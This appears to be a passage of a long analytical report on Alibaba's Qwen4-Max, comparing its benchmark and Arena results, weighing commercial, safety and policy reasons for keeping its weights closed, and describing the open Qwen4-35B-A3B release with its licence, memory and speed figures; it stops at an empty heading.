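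On an average run, Qwen4-Max therefore completed about seven fewer tasks than Opus 5.5 and 12 fewer than Kimi K3.1. With only 66 tasks, the standard error of these differences could be as high as nine points. Luck might explain much of the 11-point gap to Opus 5.5, but is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap to Kimi K3.1.

One of Alibaba's four wins is presumably the legal-agent test, with its low score of 21.3.

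Alibaba evidently left some strong rivals out of the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models are near the top of several outside rankings, so it would be surprising if Alibaba had included them and they led none of the 16 tests. Fable 5.2 had already appeared in one of those rankings the week before the launch. Omitting OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is more excusable, since it entered the same rankings only in launch week. Qwen4-Max therefore won four of the 16 tests against a partly outdated field, and it would probably win fewer against the newest models.

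### What the Artificial Analysis index measures

Alibaba chose the tests in its table. The best-known independent alternative is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that Artificial Analysis runs on every model it covers. The firm describes version 5.0.1, from November, as follows:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce documents for business projects that last several weeks, using thousands of source files |
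| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out scientific work by typing commands |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions, with part of the credit for not making answers up |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete 66 varied tasks by typing commands |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge |
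| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 physics problems |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete 657 office workflows across simulated business software |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |

Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or answers of some tests private because a developer can train on a public test, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain the answers. To make this harder, it doubled the share of private material to 40 percent on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share rose to 45 percent later that month.

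Qwen4-Max scored 43, as TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported on launch day. 一水 gave several rivals' scores the next day.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, September update | 34 |

Qwen4-Max scored nine points higher than its predecessor, even though it wrote fewer tokens per task (about 105,000, down from 171,000). It is still 16 points behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gives a median score of 44 for models it considers comparable to Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max is close to that median, while its predecessor was clearly below it.

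The gap to Moonshot's model is much smaller and may come largely from one test. If Artificial Analysis measured the same Terminal-Bench scores as Alibaba published, and if Alibaba's "Kimi K3.1" is the Pro model, that test alone would contribute

0.10 × (67.2 − 48.5) ≈ 1.9 points

to a three-point lead. Qwen4-Max also did the firm's tasks slightly more cheaply, at an average of $3.27 each compared with $3.68.

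### The 45 that Alibaba reported in September

Next to the 45 that Alibaba reported in September for an updated Qwen3.8-Max on the same index, Qwen4-Max's 43 looks like a step backwards.

It isn't, because Artificial Analysis had replaced much of the index in the meantime. Alibaba's press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, gives no version number for the rise from 40 to 45, but the 40 matches the downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B's score on version 4.3. The table shows how much a few models' scores moved as the index changed. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and Qwen's August score from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

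| Model | July–August | September, version 4.3 | November, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 40 (download) | 34 (updated service) |

The first big drop came when Artificial Analysis made the index harder. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had almost no room to improve, and added long business projects and harder terminal tasks. Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points and Qwen lost 16, though Qwen's September score is for the version without vision.

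Version 5.0 followed in October. Half of its weight comes from tests that were not in version 4.3 or that replaced easier versions. The tests Artificial Analysis dropped include GDPval-AA, which covers everyday professional work. In August only Claude Opus 5 scored higher on it than Qwen3.8-Max, although The Decoder notes that Qwen3.8-Max needed 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. Losing this test probably hurt Qwen more than most models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by four points between the two versions, so old scores can't be converted to new ones by a fixed amount.

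Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September update 34 points on version 5.0.2, the same score that 一水 reported in November. If this is the model for which Alibaba claimed 45, as seems likely, its score fell by 11 points without any change to the model. The only fair comparison with Qwen4-Max is on the newer tests, where Qwen4-Max scores 43 and the September update scores 34. For this reason, Raschka's (2026) gallery of model architectures stores scores from the two versions separately.

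The rise from 40 to 45 could still be real, because both numbers probably come from the same version. But it is weak evidence for the claim that the model improved its own training. Alibaba credited the gain to "autonomous training optimisation and post-training techniques", and post-training could include ordinary work by its engineers.

Vision may also have contributed to the gain. If the score of 40 belongs to the text-only download, the updated service had an advantage on GDP.pdf, where Artificial Analysis also supplies images of the pages. That advantage can't explain the whole gain, because GDP.pdf had a weight of 10 percent and the best model scored 33.2 percent on it in early September. Going from zero to that score would have added only about three points.

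### How users rank the model

Arena, a website that compares AI models, takes a different approach. Users see the work of models without knowing which model produced it and vote for the result they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A has rating Rₐ and model B has rating Rᵦ, the expected share of votes for A is

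1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ)/400)).

Equal ratings mean an even split, and a lead of 100 points means about 64 percent of the votes.

Qwen4-Max started in sixth place on WebDev, the ranking for web development. 一水 reported on 17 November that it had 1750 points, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By the end of the week it was ninth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which covers 16 to 22 November. Its score had gone up by a point, but three new models had entered above it: GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol.

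Arena also ranks agents. That ranking uses a percentage, which IT之家 calls net improvement, instead of an Elo rating.

| Model | WebDev | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st, 1824 | 1st, 27.44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2nd, 1819 | 2nd, 19.12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5th, 1766 | 7th, 13.91% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6th, 1765 | 3rd, 18.29% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 8th, 1754 | 11th, 11.28% |
| Qwen4-Max | 9th, 1751 | 18th, 7.3% |
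| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17th, 1683 | 24th, 3.92% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 26th, 1650 | 21st, 6.09% |

Qwen4-Max's exact WebDev rank is uncertain because it had only 1,797 votes. Its score has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so its range overlaps with those of all the models from third to tenth place. The two leaders are clearly ahead, but not by a lot. The formula predicts that Qwen4-Max would win about 40 percent of votes against Fable 5.2, about 60 percent against Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 61 percent against the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, which had 1674 points.

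As an agent, Qwen4-Max is much further from the top. It scored 7.3 percent, barely a quarter of Fable 5.2's score. IT之家 also reports confirmed task success rates of 8.87 percent for Qwen4-Max and 22.91 percent for Fable 5.2. The result is disappointing for a model that Alibaba sells mainly for long tasks, although Qwen4-Max beat both Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Qwen4-Max did better on Design Arena, another ranking site. 一水 reports that it entered the site's overall top five for agents that do design work, placing fourth for slides and fifth for spreadsheets. In spreadsheets it scored 379 Elo points more than Qwen3.7-Max and ranked 30 places higher. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 90 percent of comparisons between the two. However, Qwen3.7-Max is two generations older, so Qwen3.8-Max may already have made part of that gain.

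### Did it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro?

On launch day, Bloomberg reported a stronger claim from Alibaba, that Qwen4-Max had scored near the top of coding benchmarks and outperformed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Deccan Chronicle carried the story.

This claim is most likely based on WebDev. Qwen4-Max was near the top of that ranking at launch, just above Fable 5.1, and by the end of the week it was 68 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Terminal-Bench result contradicts the part about Kimi, if the chart's Kimi K3.1 is the Pro model. Terminal-Bench doesn't support the part about Fable 5.1 either. When Artificial Analysis ran the same test in September, Fable 5.1 scored 52.0, above the 48.5 that Alibaba reports for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba and Artificial Analysis may have used different agent software and time limits, so a direct comparison could reverse the order of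 Qwen4-Max and Fable 5.1.

The claim is therefore defensible for web pages but misleading about coding in general, because a model can be much better at building pages that people like than at repairing an unfamiliar system from the command line.

### Why the rankings disagree

The index doesn't test web design, which is part of the explanation. A model that gets much better at making web pages can rise several places on WebDev without raising its index score. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode would raise the index score by 1.5 points but might not affect the model's WebDev ranking.

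The scoring also matters, because several tests in the index give no credit for work that is nearly right. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and the model has to meet every one. If it meets each criterion 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes

0.95¹³ ≈ 51 percent of tasks.

A model that meets each criterion 90 percent of the time passes only 25 percent of tasks. Someone reading two answers side by side might not notice the difference between these models, but one would score twice as high as the other. FrontierCode also gives zero to a code change that fails any essential check, and AutomationBench gives zero if the agent breaks a rule along the way, such as by changing something it should have left alone.

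Voters can judge whether a page is attractive and pleasant to use, which automatic checks do badly. But they usually can't tell whether a long answer is correct, and once most models are good enough for ordinary requests, votes stop separating the strongest ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads both rankings in the table above, but on Arena's ranking for text conversations it has 1503 points, the same as the much older Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen4-Max had not yet entered the text ranking that week. Qwen3.8-Max was 26th, but under the formula, the first-placed Gemini 4 Carbon would get only about 56 percent of votes against it.

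The index combines fixed tests with some judging. A panel of AI models compares analysis and presentation in part of AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15 percent of the index. Arena's agent and WebDev rankings both rely on its users, but Qwen4-Max does much worse on the agent ranking, so the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as who does the judging.

Design Arena users may also miss faults in the spreadsheets they compare. In 雷峰网's test, Qwen4-Max's xhigh workbook showed errors when the journalists recalculated it, and a user could easily vote for a file like that if it looked finished.

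## Why the largest model stayed closed

Alibaba does not appear to have explained why it kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed. The best-supported explanation is that Alibaba has more control over prices and customers if nobody else can run the model. But it had much the same commercial incentive in August, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, so that incentive alone doesn't explain the change.

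### What Alibaba has said

Alibaba mentioned open models only in the last paragraph of its launch post, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. It called Max only the first appearance of Qwen4 and promised to open smaller models of the same lineage, trained with the same generation of techniques, but gave no sizes or dates and did not mention Max's weights. In China, 凤凰网 reported a similar promise to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another.

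Neither statement rules out a later release of Qwen4-Max's weights. But when Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, it promised to release the weights and did so within two weeks. It made no such promise for Qwen4-Max, and 20 days after the launch nobody outside the company could download the model.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke about the model on the company's quarterly earnings call on 19 November. His prepared remarks, which appear in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), cover the model's size, its coding and agent abilities, and a version of Apple Intelligence with Qwen built in, due to reach Chinese users in December. He did not mention weights in those remarks.

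### Selling a model that others can host

A developer pays to train a model and to run it, while a company that hosts someone else's open model pays only to run it. Suppose training costs $100 million and running the model costs $1 per million tokens (both numbers are invented). A host could charge $1.10 per million tokens and profit from the first day. At that price, the developer would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover its training costs. If it were the only seller and could charge $1.50, it would have to sell 200 trillion.

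The August licence already protected Alibaba against large hosts, but small hosts and companies serving their own staff could run Qwen3.8-Max without paying. With Qwen4-Max, such companies have to pay for every token.

Alibaba probably hadn't lost much money to such users by November, since few organizations could run a model of that size. It was more likely concerned about future losses, as better hardware allows more of them to run one.

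Closing the weights isn't obviously the most profitable choice, either. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate a commercial agreement, under which Moonshot's share can reach 30 percent, 凤凰网 reported in August, citing Reuters. If running a model costs a fraction s of the price, a developer that sells access itself keeps

1 − s

of each dollar to put towards training and profit. A developer that licenses the model at 30 percent keeps $0.30 and doesn't need any servers. For the same volume of sales, selling directly earns more only if s is below 70 percent.

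Alibaba has not published profit margins for Qwen4-Max. In the latest quarter, adjusted EBITA (profit before interest, tax and amortization) for its whole cloud business was 14.5 percent of revenue, well below 30 percent. That figure covers many products and costs besides running models, so selling access to Qwen may be far more profitable than the average. A licence also brings in money only if hosts accept its terms, and some would choose another open model instead.

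Wu came closest to giving a reason during the investor call. *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高* (陈, 2026) reports that Wu doubted an app could keep its users for long without a distinctive, stronger model behind it. Wu said that if several apps use the same model, customers can easily replace one app with another.

Alibaba sells such apps, including QwenWork, and an open Qwen4-Max would let competitors build office assistants on the same model without paying for tokens. The August licence suggests that this already worried the company, because "AI Work Assistant" was one of the two kinds of business it restricted. But Wu was discussing whether models or apps would matter more, not whether to publish weights. The same argument would also count against offering the API, which lets competitors build on Qwen4-Max. Closed weights let Alibaba set the price competitors pay and cut them off, but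 they don't give QwenWork exclusive use of the model.

### The results of 19 November

Wu was presenting the results for July to September 2026. The table uses figures from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

| July–September 2026 | Billion yuan | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud and computing revenue | 60.97 | Up 53% |
| of which AI-related products | 17.92 | At least doubled |
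| AI labs and apps, revenue | 4.44 | Up 51% |
| AI labs and apps, adjusted loss | 10.50 | 3.44 |
| Capital spending | 50.48 | Up 60% |
| Cash outflow after investment | 34.47 | Larger |

The 17.92 billion yuan is about $2.67 billion, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). At that rate Alibaba would earn more than $10 billion a year from AI products. That is a large business to protect, but the figure doesn't show how much of the money comes from access to Qwen, because it also includes computing power that AI laboratories and other companies rent to train and run models. Open weights can increase this rental income, since a company that downloads a huge model needs somewhere to run it. In August Alibaba began renting out servers built around its own M890 chip that can run models with more than two trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max was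 an obvious candidate to run on them.

Alibaba may have kept the model closed because the division that develops Qwen and runs its apps is losing money and has good reason to charge for its best product. The division's costs were about 14.9 billion yuan, or 3.4 yuan for every yuan it earned. Alibaba attributes the increase in the division's loss to spending on AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app.

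Alibaba had even more financial reason to keep its weights closed in the spring than in November. In the previous quarter the division lost 13.9 billion yuan, and Alibaba's capital spending was 67.8 billion. Weeks later the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Financial pressure makes the November decision understandable, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba chose differently in the spring.

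The open release did no visible damage. Alibaba's cloud revenue growth rose from 45 percent to 53 percent in the quarter when it released the weights of its largest model. But too few organizations could run that model for it to affect a business of this size either way, and the quarter ended well before Qwen4-Max went on sale, so the results don't show what closing the weights is worth.

A shortage of computing power may also have played a part. Wu expects worldwide demand to exceed supply for several years. On the call, Wu forecast cloud growth of 30 to 45 percent for next year. The earlier forecast was 50 percent, according to ifeng (凤凰网). Rao (饶) reports that Wu attributed the lower forecast to uncertain supply and new export controls on computing power.

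A chip shortage is as much a reason to open the weights as to close them. If Alibaba's chips are fully booked, it doesn't lose a sale when a customer runs Qwen elsewhere. Keeping the model scarce could still support its price. But Alibaba had just cut that price and later made the API faster at no extra charge, so it seems to have wanted more customers for the model and to have had the capacity to serve them.

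Alibaba may also expect to benefit from designing its models and chips together. It is using chips from its subsidiary T-Head to train the next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026), and Wu said that coordinating models and chips would lower computing costs. A company that can run its own model more cheaply than other hosts has less to fear from their competition, which again weakens the case for closing the weights.

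### A safety argument that Alibaba hasn't made

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and people who have them can train away the model's refusals. A company could reasonably open its small models but keep its most capable one closed for these reasons. Alibaba doesn't seem to have made this argument. Stan reports that Alibaba took safety measures when training Qwen4-Max, such as filtering the training data, but nothing in the account links them to the closed weights.

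Alibaba found that the model doesn't significantly help users with dangerous tasks, which could count against safety as the reason for withholding the weights. But a model that refuses dangerous requests through an API may be much more helpful to someone who has removed the refusals. Alibaba would have to test a version without refusals to know whether the weights were safe to publish, and it hasn't announced any such test.

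The safety explanation is harder to reconcile with the previous release. It accounts for the change since August only if Alibaba believes that Qwen4-Max crossed a threshold that Qwen3.8-Max did not. This is possible, particularly for cyberattacks, because Qwen4-Max is clearly a stronger model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites an analysis by the US and British governments that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as lagging significantly. That was in July, and Chinese models have improved since. In November, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reported better results on cybersecurity tasks for its GLM-5.3 model.

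A company that withholds a model for safety reasons usually benefits from saying so, because the decision makes both the company and the model look impressive. Alibaba's silence is therefore weak evidence that safety was not the reason. It is weak because Chinese developers publish little about safety in general.

### Beijing's unsettled policy

The Chinese government was considering limits on the country's best models months before the launch, and Alibaba knew. In early July, Reuters reported that officials had held a series of meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Three people familiar with the talks said the discussions concerned overseas access to the most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Two of them said the possible limits covered both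 closed models and more open ones.

Officials had not settled the scope of any restrictions, which might apply only to future models or never take effect. A discussion among Chinese legal experts in May gives an idea of what a rule could look like. Its participants proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice with the authorities.
- More advanced technology would need a security review.
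- Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

The same week, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory change might be imminent. Then, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control in the same speech. In Webster's reading, Beijing wanted both openness and security but had not yet decided how to balance them.

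Webster also explains why the government might tolerate open releases for a long time. The releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American AI firms. Political dissent seems unlikely to make the government end them, since the strongest models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors online communication. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason.

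Beijing may have told Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed. The July talks alone didn't stop the company from publishing Qwen3.8-Max a month later. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max abroad, with a separate price list in dollars, so a ban on overseas access of the kind that officials discussed can't be in force for this model, though a ban on publishing its weights could be. Other Chinese companies released large open models in the weeks after the launch, so a general ban is very unlikely, but the government could have set a threshold that those models did not reach or advised Alibaba privately. There is no direct evidence of either.

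### American calls for restrictions

American hostility to Chinese AI doesn't explain the decision well either. By July some American experts were calling for rules on the use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times, so Alibaba had reason to expect restrictions. But closing the weights would probably worry American officials more, because American companies can run an open model on their own servers but have to send their data to Alibaba to use a closed one.

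American restrictions could still make open releases less attractive to Alibaba in another way. A free model makes money only if some of its users later buy something, such as cloud services. If the US government keeps Chinese suppliers out of much of the American market, the model's American users are worth less to Alibaba. This might make Alibaba less willing to release open models over several years, but it doesn't explain a change between August and November.

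### What other Chinese developers released

Most large Chinese companies have continued to publish their best models, which makes a political or industry-wide explanation for Alibaba's decision less convincing.

| Developer | Large model of 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open, with conditions for large hosts |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | Open |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.2 | Open |
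| Tencent | Hy4 | Open |
| MiniMax | M4 | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

The entries for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai come from Webster and date from August. All three companies have updated their models since then, so the table doesn't show whether their newest ones are open. The other two releases are more recent. TechNode reported the release of the weights for Tencent's smaller Hy4 flash on 19 November and for Hy4 a day later. MiniMax M4 followed in early December with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開* (2026), a Japanese news page that lists it among open models. M4 is almost exactly as large as Qwen4-Max counting its lookup table, so size alone didn't prevent a release.

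Alibaba lacks some of the reasons start-ups have for publishing their weights. Start-ups need attention to attract investors and staff, as Webster points out. They also have few chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own computing power. Alibaba is already famous, and it owns one of the largest clouds in China.

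Tencent is a better comparison because it also has a big cloud business and sells AI apps. Its agent WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users and processes 100 trillion tokens a day, Global Times reports. Tencent published Hy4's weights, even though it would have had a strong reason to keep them closed if Wu's argument about apps and models were decisive.

The difference may be that Tencent is further behind. Hy4 trailed Qwen4-Max at both web development and agent tasks in Arena's November rankings, and a company with a weaker model gives up less by sharing it. But this isn't a general rule, because Moonshot opened Kimi K3 in July when it was ahead of Qwen.

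Open models can also become widely used. By 2 November, Z.ai's GLM models accounted for over 60 percent of the tokens processed by open-weight models, according to figures that Global Times attributes to the data company Databricks. That share may not earn Z.ai much money, but it indicates how much use Alibaba could lose among people who prefer open models.

Like Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai have both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. Among the three, Alibaba stands out for publishing the weights of one flagship and withholding those of the next.

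### August as the exception

Only one of at least seven Max models, Qwen3.8-Max, has had open weights. Someone who knew this history but not the events of August would have expected Qwen4-Max to be closed. On this view, the open release of Qwen3.8-Max is the decision that needs explaining.

Competition is a good explanation for Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max. Days before Alibaba launched the model, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest and best open model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents Alibaba's release as an answer to K3. MiniMax announced plans to open a new model in the same week as Alibaba, and *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese companies doing so. Alibaba would have looked timid beside these companies if it had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed.

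By November this pressure had probably eased. Alibaba had shown that it could publish a model of K3's size, and people could still download that model. The new releases from Tencent and MiniMax came after Qwen4-Max went on sale, so Alibaba may not have known about them when it decided.

Alibaba must have had some reason for keeping its earlier Max models closed, and the obvious one is that it wanted to sell access to them. The most plausible explanation is that Alibaba normally keeps its best model closed for this reason, and made an exception in August because Moonshot had put it under unusual pressure. This fits the known dates and doesn't require a secret order from Beijing, but it remains an inference, since nobody at Alibaba has confirmed any part of it.

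Alibaba's next steps could help show why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. If the motive is mainly commercial, the company might publish the weights once a successor has replaced the model and it earns little. If the reason is a government threshold, other Chinese developers would probably begin to withhold weights too as their models reach it. If the reason is safety, Alibaba should be reluctant to open any later model of similar ability, however old Qwen4-Max is by then.

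### Who gains and who loses

Few developers or researchers seem to have commented publicly on the closure. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for users of the programming library PyTorch, warns readers that there was no Qwen4 model they could download and run yet, based on a check of Qwen's Hugging Face page the day after the launch.

Keeping the weights closed changes little for most customers at first. They would have used the API anyway, and Qwen4-Max costs less than its predecessor. But if Alibaba raises the price or changes the model in a way they dislike, they can't move it to another host.

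Organizations that must keep their data on their own machines lose more. They can stay with Qwen3.8-Max, whose updated paid version scores nine points lower on the Artificial Analysis index and whose downloadable version can't process images. Or they can switch to a competitor's open model, in which case Alibaba loses them as well. Large hosting companies lose less than one might expect, because they would probably have needed Alibaba's permission anyway.

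Outside safety testers can't look inside the model or remove its refusals to find out what it would do for a determined attacker. Cohere's prefilling experiment with Flash-Next would work through an API only if the provider allowed prefilling. Testers also depend on Alibaba to keep the model unchanged while they work.

Testers can still do a good deal through the API. A tester looking for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls should find about ten examples in a million calls. If each call sends the same 20,000 tokens and gets 500 back, the input costs $30,000 without caching, or about $1,500 if nearly all of it is cached, and the output costs another $2,250. That is much cheaper than buying servers for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. For tests that only need the model's answers, a closed model may be easier to study.

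Keeping the weights closed gives the public some protection from misuse, because Alibaba can monitor how people use the model and correct a fault for every user at once. The amount of protection depends on how carefully Alibaba does this, which outsiders can't easily check. If Alibaba misses a pattern of abuse, nobody else has the logs needed to find it.

A provider's power to withdraw a model can also serve purposes other than safety. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, The Straits Times reports. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. If Beijing adopts the limits it discussed in July, a company in Singapore that relies on Qwen4-Max could lose access just as suddenly, while one that had downloaded Qwen3.8-Max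 would still have a working copy.

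## 4 December 2026: the first open Qwen4 model

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, 18 days after Qwen4-Max went on sale. The release began to fulfil the company's November promise to open the smaller Qwen4 models, as PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) points out. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* dates the release to 3 December, probably because it was still that evening in the United States.

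The model accepts text, images and video, and has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, and its default window is a quarter as long. Users can also turn off thinking in the new model, but not in the older download. Alibaba's paid API still offers extras such as built-in tools, according to らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026).

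智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that some developers had been looking forward to a Qwen4-27B, a successor to the popular Qwen3.8-27B. The older model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Alibaba first released a mixture-of-experts model instead.

### Why Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters

The "35B" in the name covers only the main model, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. According to PyTorchKR's summary of the model card, an n-gram table adds 20 billion parameters and a module that drafts upcoming tokens adds 2 billion. The total is 57 billion, the number on Qwen's Hugging Face page.

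The main model has 40 layers in the same pattern as Flash-Next. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from and a shared one, and for each token it runs eight of the 256 plus the shared one. If each expert consists of the usual three tables, here 2,048 by 512 numbers, the experts contain

3 × 2,048 × 512 × 257 × 40 ≈ 32.3 billion parameters,

or 92 percent of the main model.

Excluding the drafting module, the n-gram table makes up 36 percent of the parameters (20 of 55 billion), compared with 29 percent in Flash-Next and 12 percent in Qwen4-Max, which are both bigger models.

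### What the licence permits

TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) notes that the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone download the model, modify it and use it commercially. 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) adds that developers, researchers and companies everywhere can do this for free.

The licence's conditions are light. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed, but they don't have to publish their improvements. The licence also grants rights to any Alibaba patents that the released work necessarily uses, though a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those rights. It gives no warranty and no right to use the Qwen name as a brand.

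The difference from the Qwen3.8-Max licence matters most to large hosting companies, which can rent out access to Qwen4-35B-A3B without asking Alibaba. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable for those who follow its terms, so even if Alibaba stops distributing the files, it can't withdraw permission from people who already have them.

### Memory at 4 and 8 bits

Half a byte per parameter at 4 bits and one byte at 8 give this estimate:

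| Part | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 35 GB |
| Drafting module, 2 billion | 1 GB | 2 GB |
| N-gram table, 20 billion | 10 GB | 20 GB |
| Total | 28.5 GB | 57 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, because compressed formats also store scaling factors and keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, lists file sizes in its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B*. Without the table, its 4-bit versions are 20.5 to 24.7 gigabytes and its 8-bit version is 40.5 gigabytes. With the table, the 8-bit download is 62.3 gigabytes.

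The table can stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, so the graphics card needs room only for the rest of the model. InsiderLLM ran a 4-bit version on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, using 22.3 of its 24 gigabytes of memory. This confirms the claim in 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) that a compressed version runs on a single consumer card.

Using the model's full context window of a million tokens requires a larger machine, because the weights leave little room on such a card for the keys and values of a long text. InsiderLLM's setup had room for about 32,000 tokens. PyTorchKR describes a setup on an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory that is limited to 32,768 tokens, or 3 percent of the advertised window.

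### Speed on a data-centre chip and at home

On one H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor, the model generated about 330 tokens per second for a single request and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) takes these figures from Hugging Face's announcement. Each of the 64 requests would get about 42 tokens per second. The chip's 141 gigabytes of memory can hold even the uncompressed 16-bit version, which takes up 114 gigabytes.

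Total output rose only eightfold with 64 times as many requests, and the mixture-of-experts design probably explains part of this. A single token needs 3 percent of the selectable experts in a layer. If 64 tokens choose independently, they need

1 − (1 − 8/256)⁶⁴ ≈ 87 percent

of them between them, so the chip has to read far more weights from memory at every step.

InsiderLLM's tests at home are more informative about the new architecture, because they include an older model of the same headline size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

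| Setup on an RTX 3090 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | 173.2 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4-bit, table in ordinary memory | 126.6 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4-bit, table read from disk | 123.5 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 1-bit, table in ordinary memory | 138.8 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 1-bit, table on the graphics card | 2.25 |

Moving the table to disk slowed writing by only 2 percent, which supports the claim that the table doesn't need fast memory, but it slowed prompt reading by 22 percent. Forcing the table onto the card made the model about 60 times slower, presumably because the software handles that arrangement badly.

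Qwen4-35B-A3B was also 27 percent slower than its predecessor, and the gap did not narrow as the text grew to 8,000 tokens. This doesn't contradict Alibaba's efficiency claims, which concern much longer texts, but people who mostly ask short questions may find the new model slower. The software was only a day old and may improve. Even so, a cheaper RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes managed 33.7 tokens per second with many of the experts in ordinary memory, which is faster than most people read.

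Alibaba also hosts the model for $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens, PyTorchKR reports. At these prices, with no discount for cached input, the 50-step agent job that costs $0.54 with Qwen4-Max would cost about $0.22 if the small model could finish it in as many steps.

### How good it is

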